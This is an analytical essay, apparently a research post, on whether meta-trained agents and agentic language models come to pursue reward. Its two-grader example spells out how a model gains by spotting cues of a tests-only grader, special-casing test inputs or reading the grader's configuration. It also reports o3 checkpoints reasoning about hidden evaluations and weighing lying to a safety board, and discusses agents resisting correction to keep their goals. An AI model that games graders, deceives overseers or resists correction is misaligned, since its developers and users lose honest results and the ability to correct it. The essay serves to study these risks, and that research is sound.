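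In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) manipulated dopamine in mice. Many theories treat this brain chemical as a training signal. The mice chose left or right to reach one of two ports, and the port that gave rewards more often changed from time to time. Rewards strongly influenced the next choice, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons when the outcome appeared had no detectable effect on it. The same activation just after the mice chose left or right did make them more likely to repeat that choice, so the stimulation could influence behavior.

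Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a model where a recurrent network learns to predict observations and a second network learns actions from reward. A false training signal at the outcome changes the response to the port but not the next left-or-right choice. The reward that the recurrent network observes does affect that choice, because it changes the network's estimate of which port is giving rewards. In meta-RL terms, the experimenters falsified something like credited reward and left displayed reward intact. The results explain how a reward affects the next choice, but a mouse could use rewards as evidence in this way whether it wanted the reward itself or something else.

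The closest counterpart with a language model is *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which tested a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in its reinforcement learning, before safety training. The experimenters told the model to give one kind of number, while a stray field in the prompt attached a reward to the other kind. The model often followed the field, but not when they renamed it "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to what the field meant rather than copying any hint it saw. One of the researchers still concluded that "we can't tell what it is", because wanting reward for its own sake and wanting it for a further end could produce the same answers.

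Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, argue that displays in the context are an unreliable test because models may suspect that the claims there are false. They instead change the model's beliefs through training. One copy trains on invented documents which imply that graders reward a certain feature and that the model's developer prefers the opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows whose preference the model follows. This can separate A from a version of C in which the agent wants what its developer wants, because the two goals now call for opposite behavior.

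## The argument from Bayes-optimal behavior to a goal of getting reward

Training behavior alone can't tell an observer which of the four descriptions fits a meta-trained agent, but there may still be theoretical reasons to prefer one of them. One argument for a goal of getting reward starts from the theorem about Bayes-adaptive policies and has five premises:

1. Training covers tasks too varied for the network to memorize.
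2. Training therefore brings the network close to a Bayes-adaptive policy.
3. A Bayes-adaptive policy acts to maximize inferred reward in every task.
4. What explains this behavior is a single goal, which is to get reward.
5. That goal also governs what the agent does off-distribution.

If all five are true, the robot chef cooks well because it wants high ratings, and it will still want them in kitchens unlike any it trained in.

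*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (Thane Ruthenis, 2022) makes a similar argument without using the Bayesian theorem. A wrapper-mind is an agent that uses all its abilities to pursue one fixed goal. Earlier that year, nostalgebraist (2022) had argued in *wrapper-minds are the enemy* that human abilities are instead general tools that people can apply to many goals, without a fixed goal controlling them. Ruthenis replied that training on sufficiently diverse tasks pushes networks towards becoming wrapper-minds whose goal is reward. Both sides changed their positions in the discussion under the post.

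### What counts as too varied to memorize

DeepMind's AdA had only one parameter for every 70 tasks in its training pool, so it can't have stored a separate solution for each task. The first premise seems safe to assume for an agent like this.

But a huge number of tasks may need very few strategies. The slot machines of Duan and colleagues could have any payout probability between 0 and 1, so there were infinitely many possible tasks, but a player only needs to count pulls and payouts. In the lamp example, "stay if the red lamp lights up, otherwise switch" is the best policy in every trial. A network can store this rule without storing anything about reward. The premise therefore has to be about how many strategies the tasks require compared with how many the network can hold.

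Ruthenis accepts that many environments are simple in this sense. A calculator does arithmetic correctly without pursuing anything, and rules of thumb often work as well as explicit planning and take less time. One commenter worried that the appeal to diversity was circular. If training produced a capable agent with some other goal, a defender could reply that the tasks had not been diverse enough, so no such result could count against the claim.

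Ruthenis answered by defining "diverse enough" without mentioning the agent's goal. Tasks are diverse enough if no set of ready-made rules that fits in the agent's memory can handle them all, so the agent has to work out new rules as it goes. He calls the part of the agent that does this a heuristics generator. On this definition, a larger network needs more varied tasks before a heuristics generator becomes necessary, because it can hold more ready-made rules.

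### From varied tasks to a policy that maximizes return

The theorem supports the second premise if the network can represent the best policy, training finds it, and the tasks come from the training distribution. But the word "therefore" is misleading, because the theorem doesn't depend on having varied tasks. The two-machine problem has only two tasks, and its best policy is still Bayes-adaptive. With two pulls, a network can follow that policy with one memorized rule: pull the unknown machine, pull it again if it gives a reward, and otherwise pull the safe machine.

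Variety can even make the second premise harder to establish. Mikulik and colleagues used tasks small enough to solve exactly, but such tasks may also be simple enough for a few fixed rules to handle. AdA's worlds are much more likely to require a heuristics generator, but the best policy for them is unknown. So the best evidence for each premise comes from a different agent.

The third premise is almost true by definition, because a Bayes-adaptive policy always takes the action with the highest expected return. But "in every task" is too strong, since the policy may do badly in tasks that were rare in training. It maximizes return averaged over the tasks that are still possible, in the contexts that training reaches.

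The phrase "acts to maximize" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the agent's actions have the highest expected return, or that the agent chooses them in order to get reward. The theorem establishes only the first. A network that plays the video game Pong uses the ball's position to decide where to move its paddle, and a network that plays slot machines uses the payouts to decide which machine to pull. In both cases the best action depends on what the network observes, but that doesn't show what the network's goal is.

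### Why diversity might produce a goal of getting reward

The argument moves from behavior to a goal in its fourth premise. Description A (the agent wants reward) and description B (it adopts a new goal in each task) predict the same training behavior, so good performance doesn't favor either. Any reason to prefer A has to come from elsewhere, such as how training builds networks or which kind of network is simpler.

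Ruthenis argues that if the tasks are diverse enough, an agent that pursues a proxy for reward, such as a lit lamp, will earn less reward than it could in at least one of them, and training will then change the agent. Since this applies to any proxy, Ruthenis thinks an agent will be stable under training only if it aims explicitly at the reward function R. Training should also remove any additional goals, because in some tasks resources are so scarce that spending them on anything except R lowers the return.

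Training on more kinds of task rules out a proxy for reward only if some of those tasks separate the two. Suppose an agent could adopt any of 20 proxies, and each new kind of task has a 10 percent chance of separating a given proxy from reward. After 50 kinds of task, the expected number of proxies that still fit is 20 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.1. But if training consists of games and always rewards winning, no task separates "win the game" from "get reward", so adding more games doesn't rule out that proxy.

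Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), objects generally that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent need not come to value reward. This objection concerns the outer loop, which can still produce a network that infers and pursues reward even if the loop implies no goal of its own. For example, Alver and Precup's network earned 9.5 on average because its first pull was a guess. If it also had an input that identified the paying machine, training would teach it to use that input and raise the average to 10. The network would then pick a different machine from one trial to the next without ever making a bad pull. Evolutionary search and simple policy-gradient methods could both find such a policy.

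This shows that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that goes where it expects reward. It is weaker evidence about what the network represents, because the network might treat the extra input only as an instruction to "pull this one".

Turner allows that varied training may also give thoughts about reward a particular advantage. Suppose an agent trains on a thousand equally common kinds of task, including solving mazes and writing sonnets. A routine that is useful only in mazes is reinforced in one trial in a thousand. A habit of asking what earns reward could be useful in every trial, so it has up to a thousand times as many chances to be reinforced. Turner adds that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Other general habits, such as working out what the instructions ask for, would benefit just as much.

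### Equal behavior without an equal goal

A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that it conflated how an agent's motivation works (for instance, whether a single goal controls everything or many small drives compete) with what the motivation is directed at. Even if training always produced wrapper-minds, their goal might be something that correlates with R.

A capable agent with such a goal could still earn as much as an agent that wants reward. If it understands that low returns lead to changes in its weights, it has a reason to earn high returns to keep its goal. Ruthenis replied that this agent has worked out what R is and decided to pursue it, so for most purposes it *is* an R-pursuer. It would behave differently only in situations outside training, and more diverse training leaves fewer of those. The commenter answered that the agent pursues R only as far as it needs to, and would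 stop as soon as stopping served its real goal. The distinction hardly matters for premises about training behavior, but the fifth premise is about situations outside training.

A related disagreement concerns learned search and learned control. A network that searches predicts the results of several actions and picks the best. A network that uses control reacts directly to what it observes, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold. Training updates the weights only after the agent has acted and received the reward, so if a good choice depends on the latest observations, the network itself has to work out what they imply, which it may do by search or by control.

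Comparing expected payouts and following a simple rule can give identical results throughout training. In the two-machine problem where even a good machine sometimes fails to pay, if the unknown machine has paid out, the best choice for the last pull is to stay with it. A network could make this choice by comparing the unknown machine's expected payout, 0.68, with the safe machine's 0.55, or by following the rule "stay after a payout".

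Suppose a screen shows the safe machine's payout, which was 0.55 throughout training and is 0.70 today. A network that compares expected payouts would move to the safe machine, while one that follows the rule would stay where it is. Ordinary slot-machine results are almost no evidence for search, because both networks behave the same way when the payout stays at 0.55. Even a network that moved to the safe machine might be comparing the machines by something other than reward, such as the number of coins they pay out.

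### A goal worked out on the spot

Ruthenis also argued that an agent's general abilities develop together with its goal. Suppose training rewards winning races. In one episode the agent uses its heuristics generator to find ways to win the race, and in another it uses the generator to find ways to make doughnuts. Only the racing heuristics lead to reward, so training improves the generator and strengthens the habit of using it for races. After many episodes, the agent should have a powerful generator that it uses only to win.

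The commenter agreed that training links the generator to its uses but doubted that the uses would stay so narrow. In varied races the agent may need to build a boat, find fuel or map a coastline, and it will use the generator for each. The generator then becomes a tool for almost any purpose, as nostalgebraist says of human abilities. The agent needs some reason to use this tool in a new situation, but that reason could be a drive that the situation itself triggers. An agent with the standing goal "win the race" would start with no advantage in an unfamiliar world, because it would first have to find out what winning means there.

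Ruthenis later described the process in more detail. In an unfamiliar game, the agent explores, builds a model of how the game works, and passes this model to a part of itself that produces a goal for that game. The heuristics generator then looks for ways to achieve the goal. Training rewards good choices of goal, so the goals increasingly match what training rewards.

This is a plausible account of how a reward-inferring agent might work, but it fits description B at least as well as description A. The commenter pointed out that such an agent doesn't seem to pursue one fixed goal across games. It may adopt the goal of checkmate because checkmate resembles goals that led to reward before, without representing checkmate as a means to something else. By this stage Ruthenis was defending a claim about goals that correlate with reward. He did not want to link it to the idea that the agent optimizes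 reward, which he thought was "a rather wrong intuition". His argument therefore gives the fourth premise less support than the original post suggests.

### Does representing reward save space?

If several kinds of network fit the training data, training might favor the one that takes the least space to store, and a network with one goal seems simpler than a network with a thousand. But a commenter asked why a network would represent the reward function at all if it could infer a goal such as "win this game of Go" directly from the context. Leaving out the reward function would seem to save space.

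Suppose that there are a thousand games, that storing each game's winning condition takes 100 bits, and that a procedure for working out the winning condition from the context takes 5,000 bits. An agent that wants reward needs the same procedure, plus a representation of reward and a link from reward to winning.

| What the network stores | Bits |
|---|---|
| A list of a thousand winning conditions | 100,000 |
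| A procedure that produces each game's goal | 5,000 |
| The procedure, a new representation of reward, and a link | 5,000 + 180 + 20 = 5,200 |
| The procedure and a link to a representation it already has | 5,000 + 20 = 5,020 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from replacing the list with a procedure, and both kinds of agent can have the procedure. The network that never represents reward keeps only a small advantage. The commenter acknowledged that this advantage shrinks further if a network already represents reward as part of its knowledge of the world. The commenter did not consider the storage point decisive, and it would matter little in a network with plenty of spare capacity.

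When no natural goal fits all the training scenarios, the shortest description of what the agent should pursue may instead be the reward function itself. Ruthenis gives the example of training that rewards winning a race in some scenarios and punishes it in others, depending on arbitrary features of the scene. He suggests that human reward circuitry is varied enough to make the pursuit of pleasure a passable description of the goal it implies, but he expects AI training to be coherent enough to lead to several natural goals.

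If an agent can see its reward, the rule "do whatever raises the number" covers all the arbitrary exceptions, so the agent doesn't need to store them. An agent that can't see its reward still has to learn which features reverse it, so a goal of getting reward saves it nothing. The argument from simplicity is therefore strongest for agents that observe their reward in tasks with little else in common.

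An agent that reasons from reward to winning and then from winning to a move also needs more time than an agent that starts from winning, because it takes an extra step. One commenter doubted that any network that optimizes directly over its possible outputs could compete in rich environments with networks that rely on learned rules. An agent could save time by working out the local goal once, at the start of a trial, and keeping it in memory. For the rest of the trial it would work much like an agent under description B.

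### Stopping before the goal converges

Ruthenis describes training as a search for minds that need no further correction. An agent that pursues R perfectly would need none, but neither would some agents that perform badly. In the two-pull example, trying the unknown machine first has an expected total of 1.275, compared with 1.10 for the safe machine. Let p be the probability that the agent tries the unknown machine, and let z be the number the network computes to set p, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the agent already makes the best second pull, the slope that a policy-gradient method follows is

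dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(1.275 − 1.10)

The slope is about 0.044 at p = 0.5 and about 0.00017 at p = 0.001, roughly 250 times smaller, although the unknown machine is better by the same amount in both cases. The slope approaches zero as p approaches either 1, where the agent always makes the better choice, or 0, where it never does. Small updates therefore don't show that an agent has reached the best policy.

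Goals can get stuck in the same way. Training can only strengthen thoughts and actions that occur, so if an agent settles early on a proxy and seldom tries anything else, training has little opportunity to build a better goal. The commenter compared this with human evolution. A mutation that made people plan only for the spread of their genes might have done very well, but it was probably never within reach of the human gene pool.

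The commenter saw a continuum from an agent that has simply stopped exploring to one that understands its training and deliberately keeps its goal from changing. The pressure towards the true reward would have to finish aligning the agent's goal before the agent reached that second stage. Ruthenis agreed that training would not align an agent's goal perfectly and that a capable agent would eventually resist correction. But he expected a long period before then in which training could bring the goal closer to reward. He noted that modern humans spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers, still subject to natural selection.

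Ruthenis also argued that an agent whose goal stopped improving would stop becoming more capable, since training strengthens abilities only when they raise the return. This holds only if all updates come from episode reward. If the agent also learns by predicting its observations, its abilities can grow while its goal stays the same. The commenter thought that training on episode reward alone was unlikely to produce a sophisticated agent. The argument may therefore not work best for the agents that matter most.

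### From training to new situations

The case for the fifth premise is that a goal that guides an agent through thousands of different tasks has already proved useful in unfamiliar conditions. It would be odd for the agent to abandon that goal when it leaves the training distribution, since it may not even notice that it has left. Ruthenis adds that every new training scenario rules out more alternatives to R. In the ideal case of complete diversity and perfect training, only R would be left.

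The commenter rejected this ideal as a guide to real training. An agent can learn every detail of R as a fact about the world without adopting R as its goal. Training also gives feedback on only a tiny part of a practically unlimited range of situations. To cover the rest, the designers would have to anticipate every situation that a capable agent might bring about.

Even a long training record may not show which goal an agent has. Suppose winning and reward coincide in all of a million independent training trials. By a standard statistical rule, we can then say with 95 percent confidence that they differ in less than about three in a million trials of that kind. This bound doesn't apply if the agent enters a setting where every trial includes a lever that gives reward without winning. An agent that wants reward and an agent that wants to win would have identical records until the first lever,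 where they would act differently.

Adapting well to new tasks doesn't show which goal an agent has either. AdA's success on unfamiliar tasks shows that its abilities generalize, but each task still gave it a goal and rewarded it for reaching that goal, so an agent that wanted reward and an agent that adopted each task's goal would both have done well.

The theorem thus supports the second and third premises, given its assumptions and if we read "acts to maximize" as a description of the agent's actions. To support the fourth, researchers would need evidence about how the network selects its actions, or about what it chooses when reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it. The fifth would require the same preference to persist in situations unlike those in training, including ones where pursuing reward means failing at the task.

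## How far agentic training of language models fits the theory

Companies and research groups now train language models as agents on large collections of coding, search and tool-use tasks. The theory of Bayes-adaptive policies applies to these models only if their training resembles meta-RL.

### Four conditions for an inner loop

The AI safety company Conjecture lists four conditions under which reinforcement learning leads to an agent that learns within a trial. According to Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), the agent needs

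- observations that correlate with reward;
- observations that correlate with its past actions;
- a memory that persists through time;
- training on a distribution of tasks.

If the agent's observations reflect reward and its past actions, it can work out which actions brought it closer to a valuable state. It has to represent the current task to do this, since a state that is valuable in one task may be worthless in another. Memory and a task distribution have the same role here as in *RL²*.

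Conjecture argues that most reinforcement learning meets these conditions by default. Even a single maze counts as a task distribution if the agent starts from random positions. Almost any training meets the conditions by this standard, so meeting them shows that an inner loop is possible and useful, but not how much of one a network will learn.

In agentic training, the model receives a task prompt and writes its reasoning and an action, such as a shell command. The environment runs the command and adds the output to the context. This repeats until the model stops or runs out of turns or context. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a common way to assign credit, in which unit tests check the result and only fully correct attempts receive a sparse reward. The training algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same task and makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more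 likely. GRPO is the best-known algorithm of this type.

Such a model observes the effects of its past actions, because its context contains its commands and their output. The context also serves as its memory, and the files it edits can store information too. But this memory usually lasts for only one attempt, so most trials have a single episode, in which the model can learn from a failed command but not from a failed submission. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which relates long-lived language agents to *RL²*, notes a lack of training dedicated to self-improvement over a long series of tasks.

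The task distribution is broad. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a single stage of reinforcement learning that covers terminal use, software engineering, search, mathematics, safety, chat and more. The tool-use training in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) spans over 150 simulated API domains, with tool names randomized so that the model can't rely on memorized ones. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that recent work often varies the tasks and environments but keeps the same harness, the software through which the model acts; NVIDIA varied the harness too.

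However, prompts usually state what the model has to do, so even a wide range of tasks leaves it little to infer about which task it faces. This makes the training similar to the easier multi-task version of meta-RL. The model still isn't told how an unfamiliar codebase works, which tests the grader will run, or what else the grader checks. Inferring the type of grader is useful only if graders differ, because the weights could store a rule that all graders shared, just as they can store the fixed reward function in Leike's bandit.

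The observations that correlate with reward are mostly indirect. Credit comes at the end, and the model usually can't see the grader, so reward is credited but not displayed. In *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model builds web pages and can check them with a tool that covers a changing subset of the quality measures and applies relaxed thresholds. After the model submits a page, hidden graders apply all the measures, AI judges add their scores, and the whole attempt gets a single reward. Passing the check is therefore evidence of a high reward but doesn't guarantee one.

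Language models seem to keep track of such evidence internally. *The Value Axis* (2026) generates 300 conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a criterion it doesn't know, such as "include a metaphor", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. It derives a direction from a model's activations on these conversations and concludes that this direction encodes whether the model is on the right track. The feedback is explicit in these conversations, whereas a coding agent usually has to judge its progress from error messages and test results.

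### An example with two graders

Suppose a coding task is equally likely to have either of two graders. The first only runs tests, and the second also reads the code. The model can work honestly, which succeeds 60 percent of the time under either grader, or take a shortcut, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs. The shortcut earns 1 from the first grader and 0 from the second.

With no other information, the shortcut has an expected return of 0.50, so honest work is better at 0.60. Now suppose that a cue, perhaps a certain layout of the project folder, appears with probability 0.9 under the tests-only grader and 0.3 under the code-reading one. If the model sees the cue, the posterior probability of the tests-only grader is

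0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The shortcut is now worth 0.75, and honest work is still worth 0.60. If the cue is absent, the probability of the tests-only grader falls to 0.125 and honest work is much better. The cue appears in 60 percent of tasks overall, which gives these average returns:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 0.50 |
| Always work honestly | 0.60 |
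| Take the shortcut only after the cue | 0.69 |
| Know the grader and choose accordingly | 0.80 |

Training therefore favors the policy that responds to the cue, although the model never sees a reward.

The best policy also depends on things the designers can change. The shortcut is better only when the probability of a tests-only grader is above 0.6. If fewer than a third of training tasks used such a grader, the probability would stay below 0.6 even after the cue. The shortcut would also not be better after the cue if the model's honest work succeeded more than 75 percent of the time.

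Knowing the grader for certain would raise the average return from 0.69 to 0.80. If the model could identify the grader by reading a configuration file, training would favor reading it as long as doing so lowered the average return by less than 0.11. An agent may thus learn to investigate its grader, as a slot-machine player tries an unknown machine, because the information can raise its return.

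A network might approximate such choices by sampling a few likely versions of the world and weighing the best action in each, though this is conjecture. A language model could do this in its written reasoning, but a learned rule such as "take the shortcut after the cue" would produce the same behavior.

### Training over repeated attempts

Ordinary agentic training credits each attempt separately, so it doesn't reward the model for using an early attempt as an experiment. Showing an untrained model its past attempts and rewards doesn't reliably produce this behavior. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) concludes that models used this way behave more as if they were imitating examples than learning from reward.

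The method of Jiang and colleagues, called LaMer, instead adds up returns across as many as three attempts at the same task:

G = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns of the three episodes. A trial ends as soon as an attempt succeeds, and the environment displays to the model whether each attempt succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks that LaMer and the strongest ordinary method in the same experiments solved within one attempt and within three.

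| Task | Ordinary, one | Ordinary, three | LaMer, one | LaMer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Web shop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

(The paper's abstract gives the gains for Minesweeper and the web shop in the wrong order. They are 19 and 14 points.)

On Minesweeper, LaMer does worse than the ordinary model on the first attempt but better by the third. If a success counts as 1 and discounting within an episode is ignored, LaMer's value under the formula is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the ordinary model. A Bayes-adaptive policy can also accept a worse first attempt in exchange for better later ones.

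The chance of at least one success rises with each additional attempt, so these figures don't prove that the model learns from its failures. If each attempt at Minesweeper independently had a 44.1 percent chance of success, about 83 percent of tasks would be solved within three attempts. LaMer's attempts are also more varied than the ordinary model's, which could account for part of its gain. A stronger sign of learning is that the model's success depends on what it keeps in memory. On Sokoban, it solved 34.8 percent of tasks when it kept only the record of past attempts, and 56.4 percent when it kept only its written reflections on them. The training algorithm credits each reflection with the reward of the next episode, so the model also learns what is useful to write down.

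The success rate in each separate episode is a better test of learning, because it can fall as well as rise. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle, Blackjack and Minesweeper, with three episodes per trial, rewarding it for each episode it won. They then tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind, neither of which was part of this training.

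In the third episode, the model trained across episodes solved 55 percent of mazes, compared with 45 percent for a model with ordinary training on the same games and 22 percent for the original model. On Mastermind, training across episodes raised the success rate from 27 to 59 percent, while ordinary training lowered it to 21 percent. The model trained across episodes also improved from each episode to the next in both games, which a policy that ignored its history could do only by chance.

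This is the clearest evidence here that meta-training teaches a language model a way of learning that transfers, but it covers only five training games and two test games. The test games were not used in the reinforcement learning stage, but the model may well have read about mazes and Mastermind in pretraining. Lin and colleagues limited trials to three episodes because the whole history had to fit within about 32,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

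Yang and colleagues made the hidden task variable another player. In their MAGE experiments, the model plays several rounds of tic-tac-toe or a simple form of poker against one opponent drawn from a pool. Nobody tells it which strategy the opponent uses, so it has to infer this from play. Each episode's reward is its improvement over the previous one. Without discounting, these differences add up to the result of the final episode:

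R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

The actual training discounts later episodes, so early results still count for something.

MAGE had a success rate of 67.2 percent against a search-based opponent at tic-tac-toe, compared with 60.2 percent for LaMer and 41.4 percent for the best ordinary method. A version trained against one opponent did slightly better than MAGE against the search-based opponent, but adapted more slowly to a stronger one that neither version had trained against. This fits Conjecture's condition about task distributions, because an agent trained against one opponent has less to infer, and training can favor a fixed strategy. In the web shop, MAGE's success rate rose from 66.4 percent to 100 percent over five episodes, but this rate again counts tasks solved at least once.

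### Reasoning when no reward is visible

A model solving a mathematics problem usually gets no feedback until it has given its final answer. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the Bayes-adaptive framework to this case to try to explain why a model might benefit from abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another.

The argument starts with a problem that has four equally likely answers. A policy that can't respond to feedback has to commit to one answer and is right a quarter of the time, while one that can try answers until one earns reward always finds the right one. This advantage grows exponentially in a larger tree of possibilities. But the argument relies on a reward signal after each try, which the model lacks when it solves a new problem. The weights therefore have to store a way to judge from the reasoning so far whether an answer is likely to be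 right.

To train this, Zhang and colleagues sample five solutions to each problem. Each of the resulting answers, along with the correct one, defines a hypothetical task in which that answer earns the reward. The weight of hypothesis i is

wᵢ ∝ π(yᵢ | c) × Π exp(−β|rₜ − rᵢₜ|)

The first factor is the model's own probability for answer yᵢ in context c. The product compares the rewards rₜ observed in training with the rewards rᵢₜ that the hypothesis predicts, so a hypothesis loses weight when its predictions are wrong. The training algorithm then credits each reasoning step with its value averaged over the hypotheses.

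Compared with GRPO, the method modestly raised average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks, from 58.4 to 60.3 percent for the smallest model, from 63.5 to 65.1 percent for a larger one, and from 58.9 to 59.3 percent for a third. The smallest model also used up to 50 percent fewer tokens than its GRPO counterpart, so the method may improve how efficiently a model explores more than it expands what the model can solve.

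Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model can do well in training without learning to explore. They trained a model with GRPO on several passes through the same problems, limiting its responses to 32 tokens. The model learned to skip reasoning and state only the answer. Its training accuracy eventually matched that of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems. This is consistent with the Bayesian result, because if the prompt identifies a problem from a finite set and the network has room to store the answer, nothing about the task is hidden, and recalling the answer is an optimal policy for the training distribution.

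### When the feedback is false

A reward-inferring agent relies on its observations being as informative as they were in training. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they are not. Its models write a program, see one public test that the program failed, and revise the program. The credited reward is the share of hidden tests that the program passes, so the failed test gives the model evidence about a reward it can't see.

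In COBALT's training, the model is given a saved record of earlier attempts, writes only the next program, and gets credit for that program alone. It has a memory, but the return never includes later turns, so training doesn't directly reward using a turn to gather information. Even so, the models trained on at most three turns kept improving over eight turns.

Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 problems so that correct programs would fail them. All six models they examined, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse over successive turns as they changed correct programs to fit the faulty tests. The models added a special case for a particular input to some programs and changed others so that they solved a different problem.

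Training increased the number of such errors from 61 to 196 for one model with 8 billion parameters and from 229 to 855 for another, Qwen3-8B. These are counts rather than rates, so some of the rise may come from the models writing more correct programs that they could then spoil. But Qwen's success rate on the normal problems rose only from 47.4 to 56.9 percent, which is too little to explain almost four times as many errors. GPT-5 sorted the errors into types, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of the 50 errors they had labeled by hand.

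The Bayesian account offers an explanation. If every test in training is right, a failed test proves that the program is wrong, however confident the model was. Suppose instead that a correct program fails the displayed test 30 percent of the time and an incorrect one 90 percent of the time. A model that was 80 percent sure of its program should then still be 57 percent sure after a failure:

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.57

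Chen and colleagues changed the training distribution in this way by adding examples with swapped tests. The errors fell from 196 to 119 in one model and from 855 to 85 in Qwen. Over eight turns, Qwen's success rate on the altered problems rose from 47.7 to 50.5 percent with the added data, but fell from 47.0 to 41.4 percent without it. Performance on a separate benchmark with correct tests dropped slightly, as would be expected of a model that relies less on tests.

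Chen and colleagues call the errors "in-context reward hacking", but a model that breaks a correct program to satisfy a false test loses credited reward, so the errors are poor evidence that a model wants reward. It could equally be trying to solve the problem and trusting bad information. The special cases, which rose in Qwen from 73 to 435, are harder to interpret. They might show that the model cares about passing the visible test, or they might be a low-risk hedge, since an exception for one input leaves the rest of the program intact.

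### Where the fit is loose

A language model begins reinforcement learning with expectations from pretraining about what programs, tests and requests are usually like. In the theory, the agent's prior is the training distribution, but a short training run may only partly replace these expectations. Lin and colleagues, for example, used just 100 updates. *ECHO* (2026) notes that such implicit priors make a language agent's posterior hard to inspect.

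Some training deliberately keeps the model close to its starting point. The web-page project includes a small penalty for departing from a reference policy. For a single decision, the best policy under such a penalty is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/β)

where π₀ is the reference policy, Q(a) is the expected return of action a, and β is the strength of the penalty. In the two-grader example, the shortcut is worth 0.15 more than honest work after the cue. If the reference model takes it 1 percent of the time and β is 0.1, the trained model will take it only about 4 percent of the time. With β at 0.01, it will take it almost always.

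Supervised training on other models' work also complicates the fit with the theory. NVIDIA's pipeline starts with a large amount of it, and for some kinds of code keeps only correct solutions. If a company kept only successful attempts in the two-grader example, every shortcut in the data would come from an attempt graded only by tests. A model that imitated this data might make the error of learning from its own actions, by treating the start of its own shortcut as evidence that the grader doesn't read code. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts should tend to correct this error.

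Later training stages may not use the grader's verdict directly either. After reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trains the model to match more than ten specialized teacher models, which provide dense training signals throughout an attempt. The final model may then learn how to respond to graders from its teachers.

The number of environments is large but finite, so a model may learn to recognize each one. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a "task-retrieval" mode, in which the model behaves like a Bayesian whose prior covers only the training tasks. A new kind of grader then has a prior probability of zero, and the model can only treat it as a familiar one. Randomized tool names and varied harnesses make recognition harder, but they don't vary how graders judge the work.

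Training also stops short of the optimum, partly because a group-based algorithm learns only from differences between attempts in the same group. If the model tries the shortcut once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 will include the shortcut only 1.6 percent of the time. Training may therefore never establish a shortcut or a way of exploring that would raise the return. *ECHO* warns that crediting only outcomes can lock agents into behavior that yields little information.

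Many of these algorithms also divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which changes what training maximizes. Suppose the model takes the shortcut in half of its attempts. Then 80 percent of attempts succeed under the tests-only grader, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and 30 percent succeed under the code-reading grader, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the tests-only tasks slightly more influence. As a result, training pushes towards the shortcut once the probability of a tests-only grader exceeds about 0.57, even though the shortcut has the higher expected return only above 0.60.

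## Evidence that language models act on what they think is graded

In the two-grader coding example, the policy with the highest return looks for signs of which grader it faces and acts on them. Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception and related behavior, have looked for similar behavior in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They studied checkpoints, copies of the model from different points in a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training.

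The researchers tested whether the model thinks about its grader and whether its beliefs about the grader change what it does. They did not test whether the model is Bayes-optimal, and nobody could calculate the Bayes-adaptive policy for training this varied. Their three studies use checkpoints from the same training run, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement across three different models would be.

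### Reasoning about oversight outside the story

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses "metagaming" to describe a model reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story in its prompt. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In one of the paper's tests, the model fills in a private survey that will decide which powers it gets, then has to give a copy to a safety board that rejects power-seeking answers. In one sample, the model considered lying to the board but cited the risk that a "hidden evaluation", which is not part of the story, might compare the two versions.

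A second model read the reasoning that the checkpoints wrote before acting and flagged any metagaming. The share of flagged samples rose over training in alignment tests and in difficult engineering tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted a narrower category, samples in which the model says it seems to be in an alignment test. In the alignment tests, the share of these samples rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stage of training included no alignment environments. The share stayed at zero in the engineering tasks.

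Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, though it would give the model more chances to mention a grader. In a test called Log Falsification, the model has to record values that exceed a limit and faces penalties if it records them honestly. Metagaming rose steadily in this test while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length.

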